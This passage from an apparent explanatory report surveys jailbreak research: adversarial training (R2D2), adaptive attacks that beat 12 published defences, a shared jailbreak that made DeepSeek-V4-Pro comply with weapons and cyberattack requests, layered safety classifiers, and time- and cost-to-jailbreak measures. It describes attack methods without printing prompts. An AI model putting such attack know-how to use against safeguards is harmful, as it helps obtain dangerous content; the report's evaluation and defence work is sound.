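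Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the full experiment or test for statistical significance, and they don't claim a general ranking of attacks. Their results are better evidence that rankings change easily than that any one attack is best.

### Attacks on the same defence

A single defence can also affect different attacks very differently. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model called R2D2 to resist GCG. They kept a pool of 180 requests with suffixes and repeatedly updated some of the suffixes by running a few steps of GCG on the current version of the model. If x is a request with its suffix and t is the agreeable opening that GCG wants, training minimized

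−log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(refusal | x) + loss on ordinary conversations.

The first term makes the agreeable opening less likely, the second makes a fixed refusal more likely, and the third helps the model stay useful. Keeping the suffixes from one step to the next saved a lot of time, since building one from scratch took about 20 minutes.

R2D2 is best compared with Zephyr, which started from the same base model. GCG succeeded 69.5% of the time on Zephyr and 5.5% on R2D2. The success rate of the trigger search fell from 62.3% to zero, and that of handwritten prompts fell from 66.0% to 13.6%. But PAIR's success rate fell only from 58.8% to 48.0%, and TAP's from 66.5% to 60.8%. Training against one kind of search protected R2D2 from similar searches but did little against prompts written by another model.

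Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, criticise more broadly how researchers test defences. Many tests use a fixed list of old attacks, or a standard search that is not adapted to the defence, whereas a determined attacker would study the defence first. The team attacked 12 published defences in this way and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, though the success rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. They checked the successful attacks by hand.

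"The Attacker Moves Second" used four kinds of attack. The first was GCG. In the second, a language model wrote prompts, saw the replies and a score, and was trained by reinforcement learning to write better prompts. The third was an evolutionary search in which a language model revised the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

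Only two of the 12 defences mainly target jailbreaks. One of them, RPO, uses a gradient search to find protective text to add to the prompt, much as GCG finds adversarial text. GCG succeeded against RPO 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. The other defence, circuit breakers, had earlier cut the average success rate of various single-turn attacks to 3.8%, but reinforcement learning succeeded against it on every request.

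RPO was the only defence on which the researchers tried GCG, so the near-tie there doesn't show that gradient search is generally as good as reinforcement learning. They call current gradient attacks unreliable and recommend methods that work directly with text. Their reinforcement learning attack also had generous conditions, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each request and an attacker model that could read how the defence worked.

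Nasr and colleagues could compare people with the evolutionary search only on prompt injection, in 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, with up to 800 queries in each, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favours the people, because many participants tried each scenario while the search ran once. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

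Most individual attempts by people failed, even when the group as a whole always succeeded. In a challenge with one of the stronger defences, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded against each of the six models.

The same experiments show that a fixed attack can be misleading. The standard template in the prompt injection benchmark never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the evolutionary search succeeded in 75% of the scenarios. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among its successful attacks, so the improvement seems to have come from adapting known ideas to the target.

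### Deployed systems

Tests on models from 2023 can't show how safe a current service is. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *Security Stress Test* on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a recent open-weight model. The model refused every plain request they sent about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. With each of three attacks, it complied with 98% to 100% of the requests in every area.

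The most successful attack was a jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked on every request without any changes. Struppek and colleagues estimate that using it takes an attacker about 15 minutes, compared with 45 and 150 minutes to develop the other two. None of the three required machine learning expertise. A fixed prompt passed from user to user, as DAN was in 2022, could still defeat the safety training of a major model in 2026.

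The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The published summary omits the number of requests and the method used to judge the answers, so the exact percentages are hard to compare with other studies. But ordinary differences between judges are too small to explain the gap between no successes with plain requests and almost complete success with a jailbreak.

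DeepSeek can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can retrain it, block a known prompt or add separate safeguards.

### Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs

Anthropic has published two versions of such a safeguard. The first, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), uses one classifier to check what the user sends and another to check the model's answer as it is being written. Anthropic wrote a set of rules, or constitution, that defines harmful and permitted content, and used it to generate training examples for both classifiers. When a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples.

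*Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its output classifier mitigates many common attacks, including GCG and many-shot jailbreaking. The input classifier catches attempts to get around the output classifier.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a second version with three main changes. One is that the classifier now judges an answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer that looks harmless alone may be harmful in context. Another is that classifiers needing little compute check all traffic first and send only suspicious exchanges to one that needs much more. Suppose the first check uses 1 unit of compute, the second uses 100, and 2% of exchanges need both. The average is then 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3 units per exchange, compared with 100 for running the second check every time.

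The third change uses linear probes, which read the model's internal state. If h is the list of numbers in that state and w is a list of learned weights, a probe calculates

score = w · h + b,

where b is a constant. The model has already computed h to write its answer, so the probe adds very little work. Perez and Sharma combined probes with the separate classifiers. The complete system cost 40 times less to run than a version that used the full classifier on every exchange.

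The system also refused only 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic, while the stricter perplexity filter of 2023 flagged 8.9% of ordinary prompts. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got the system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. An attack that got full answers to seven of the questions would not have counted as successful, so some attackers may still have got harmful answers.

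The detectors that Nasr and colleagues defeated were also separate classifiers, but they were mostly small models that looked for prompt injections. The search received each detector's confidence score after every attempt, which made the attack easier to improve. A customer wouldn't normally see that score, and the company might notice repeated failures and block the account. The results are a reason to distrust simple filters, but they don't show how well a layered commercial system would do.

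### Effort to the first success

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. AISI counts a jailbreak as universal if it extracts forbidden information across a range of requests, with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. On requests about biological misuse, the first took 10 minutes to break with a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

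An attack success rate would not have shown this difference. Once the experts had found a jailbreak for each system, the two attacks performed about equally well. Before that, a test with a fixed list of failed attacks would have given a rate near zero for the second system. The rate for a strong safeguard can therefore be near 0% or 100%, depending on whether the testers have found the right attack yet. The time it took to find that attack shows how much work the safeguard added for an attacker.

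That work matters because an attacker may give up, run out of money or lose their account before succeeding. It also gives the company time to notice and respond.

A single measurement of time depends partly on luck, however. Suppose an expert has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of work, and two systems are equally hard to break. The probability that the second takes at least r times as long as the first is

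1/(1 + r).

For r = 40, roughly the gap AISI found, the probability is about 2%, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. For r = 3, it is 25%, so a threefold gap between two single tests would be weak evidence of a real difference.

Tests that find no jailbreaks also leave the true rate uncertain. If testers found jailbreaks at a constant average rate, 1,700 hours without one would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate of about one every 570 hours. Real attackers learn as they go, so their later hours are more likely to produce a jailbreak than this calculation assumes.

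AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique that generates them for the best-defended systems. Automation could make expert hours a less useful measure, because a program that replaces the expert may need little human time.

FAR.AI measures how hard a model is to jailbreak in money instead of time. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), it broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts and used a program to recombine them into several hundred thousand prompts. It then estimated how much an attacker using the same program would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology.

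| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all areas, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, estimated at more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, estimated at more than $14,000 |

These prices apply to one program and one set of techniques, some of which FAR.AI held back. A skilled person who learned from the results could do much better, and for some models such expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks found about tenfold. FAR.AI also warns that the lack of a known universal jailbreak doesn't prove a model is secure.

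Readers also cannot convert FAR.AI's figures in dollars into AISI's figures in hours, because the two organizations define a universal jailbreak differently. Anthropic's test with eight questions uses a third definition.

Both organizations nevertheless found very large differences between systems from about the same period. AISI attributes them mostly to how much work a company puts into its safeguards. It found that a model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). The same system was also often much harder to jailbreak for requests about biological misuse than for other harmful requests, partly because some companies use extra classifiers only for that subject.

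The effort needed to jailbreak a model can also fall suddenly. A jailbreak that took an expert seven hours to find may take the next person minutes to copy, unless the company blocks it first. Someone had already found a jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro before the model came out.
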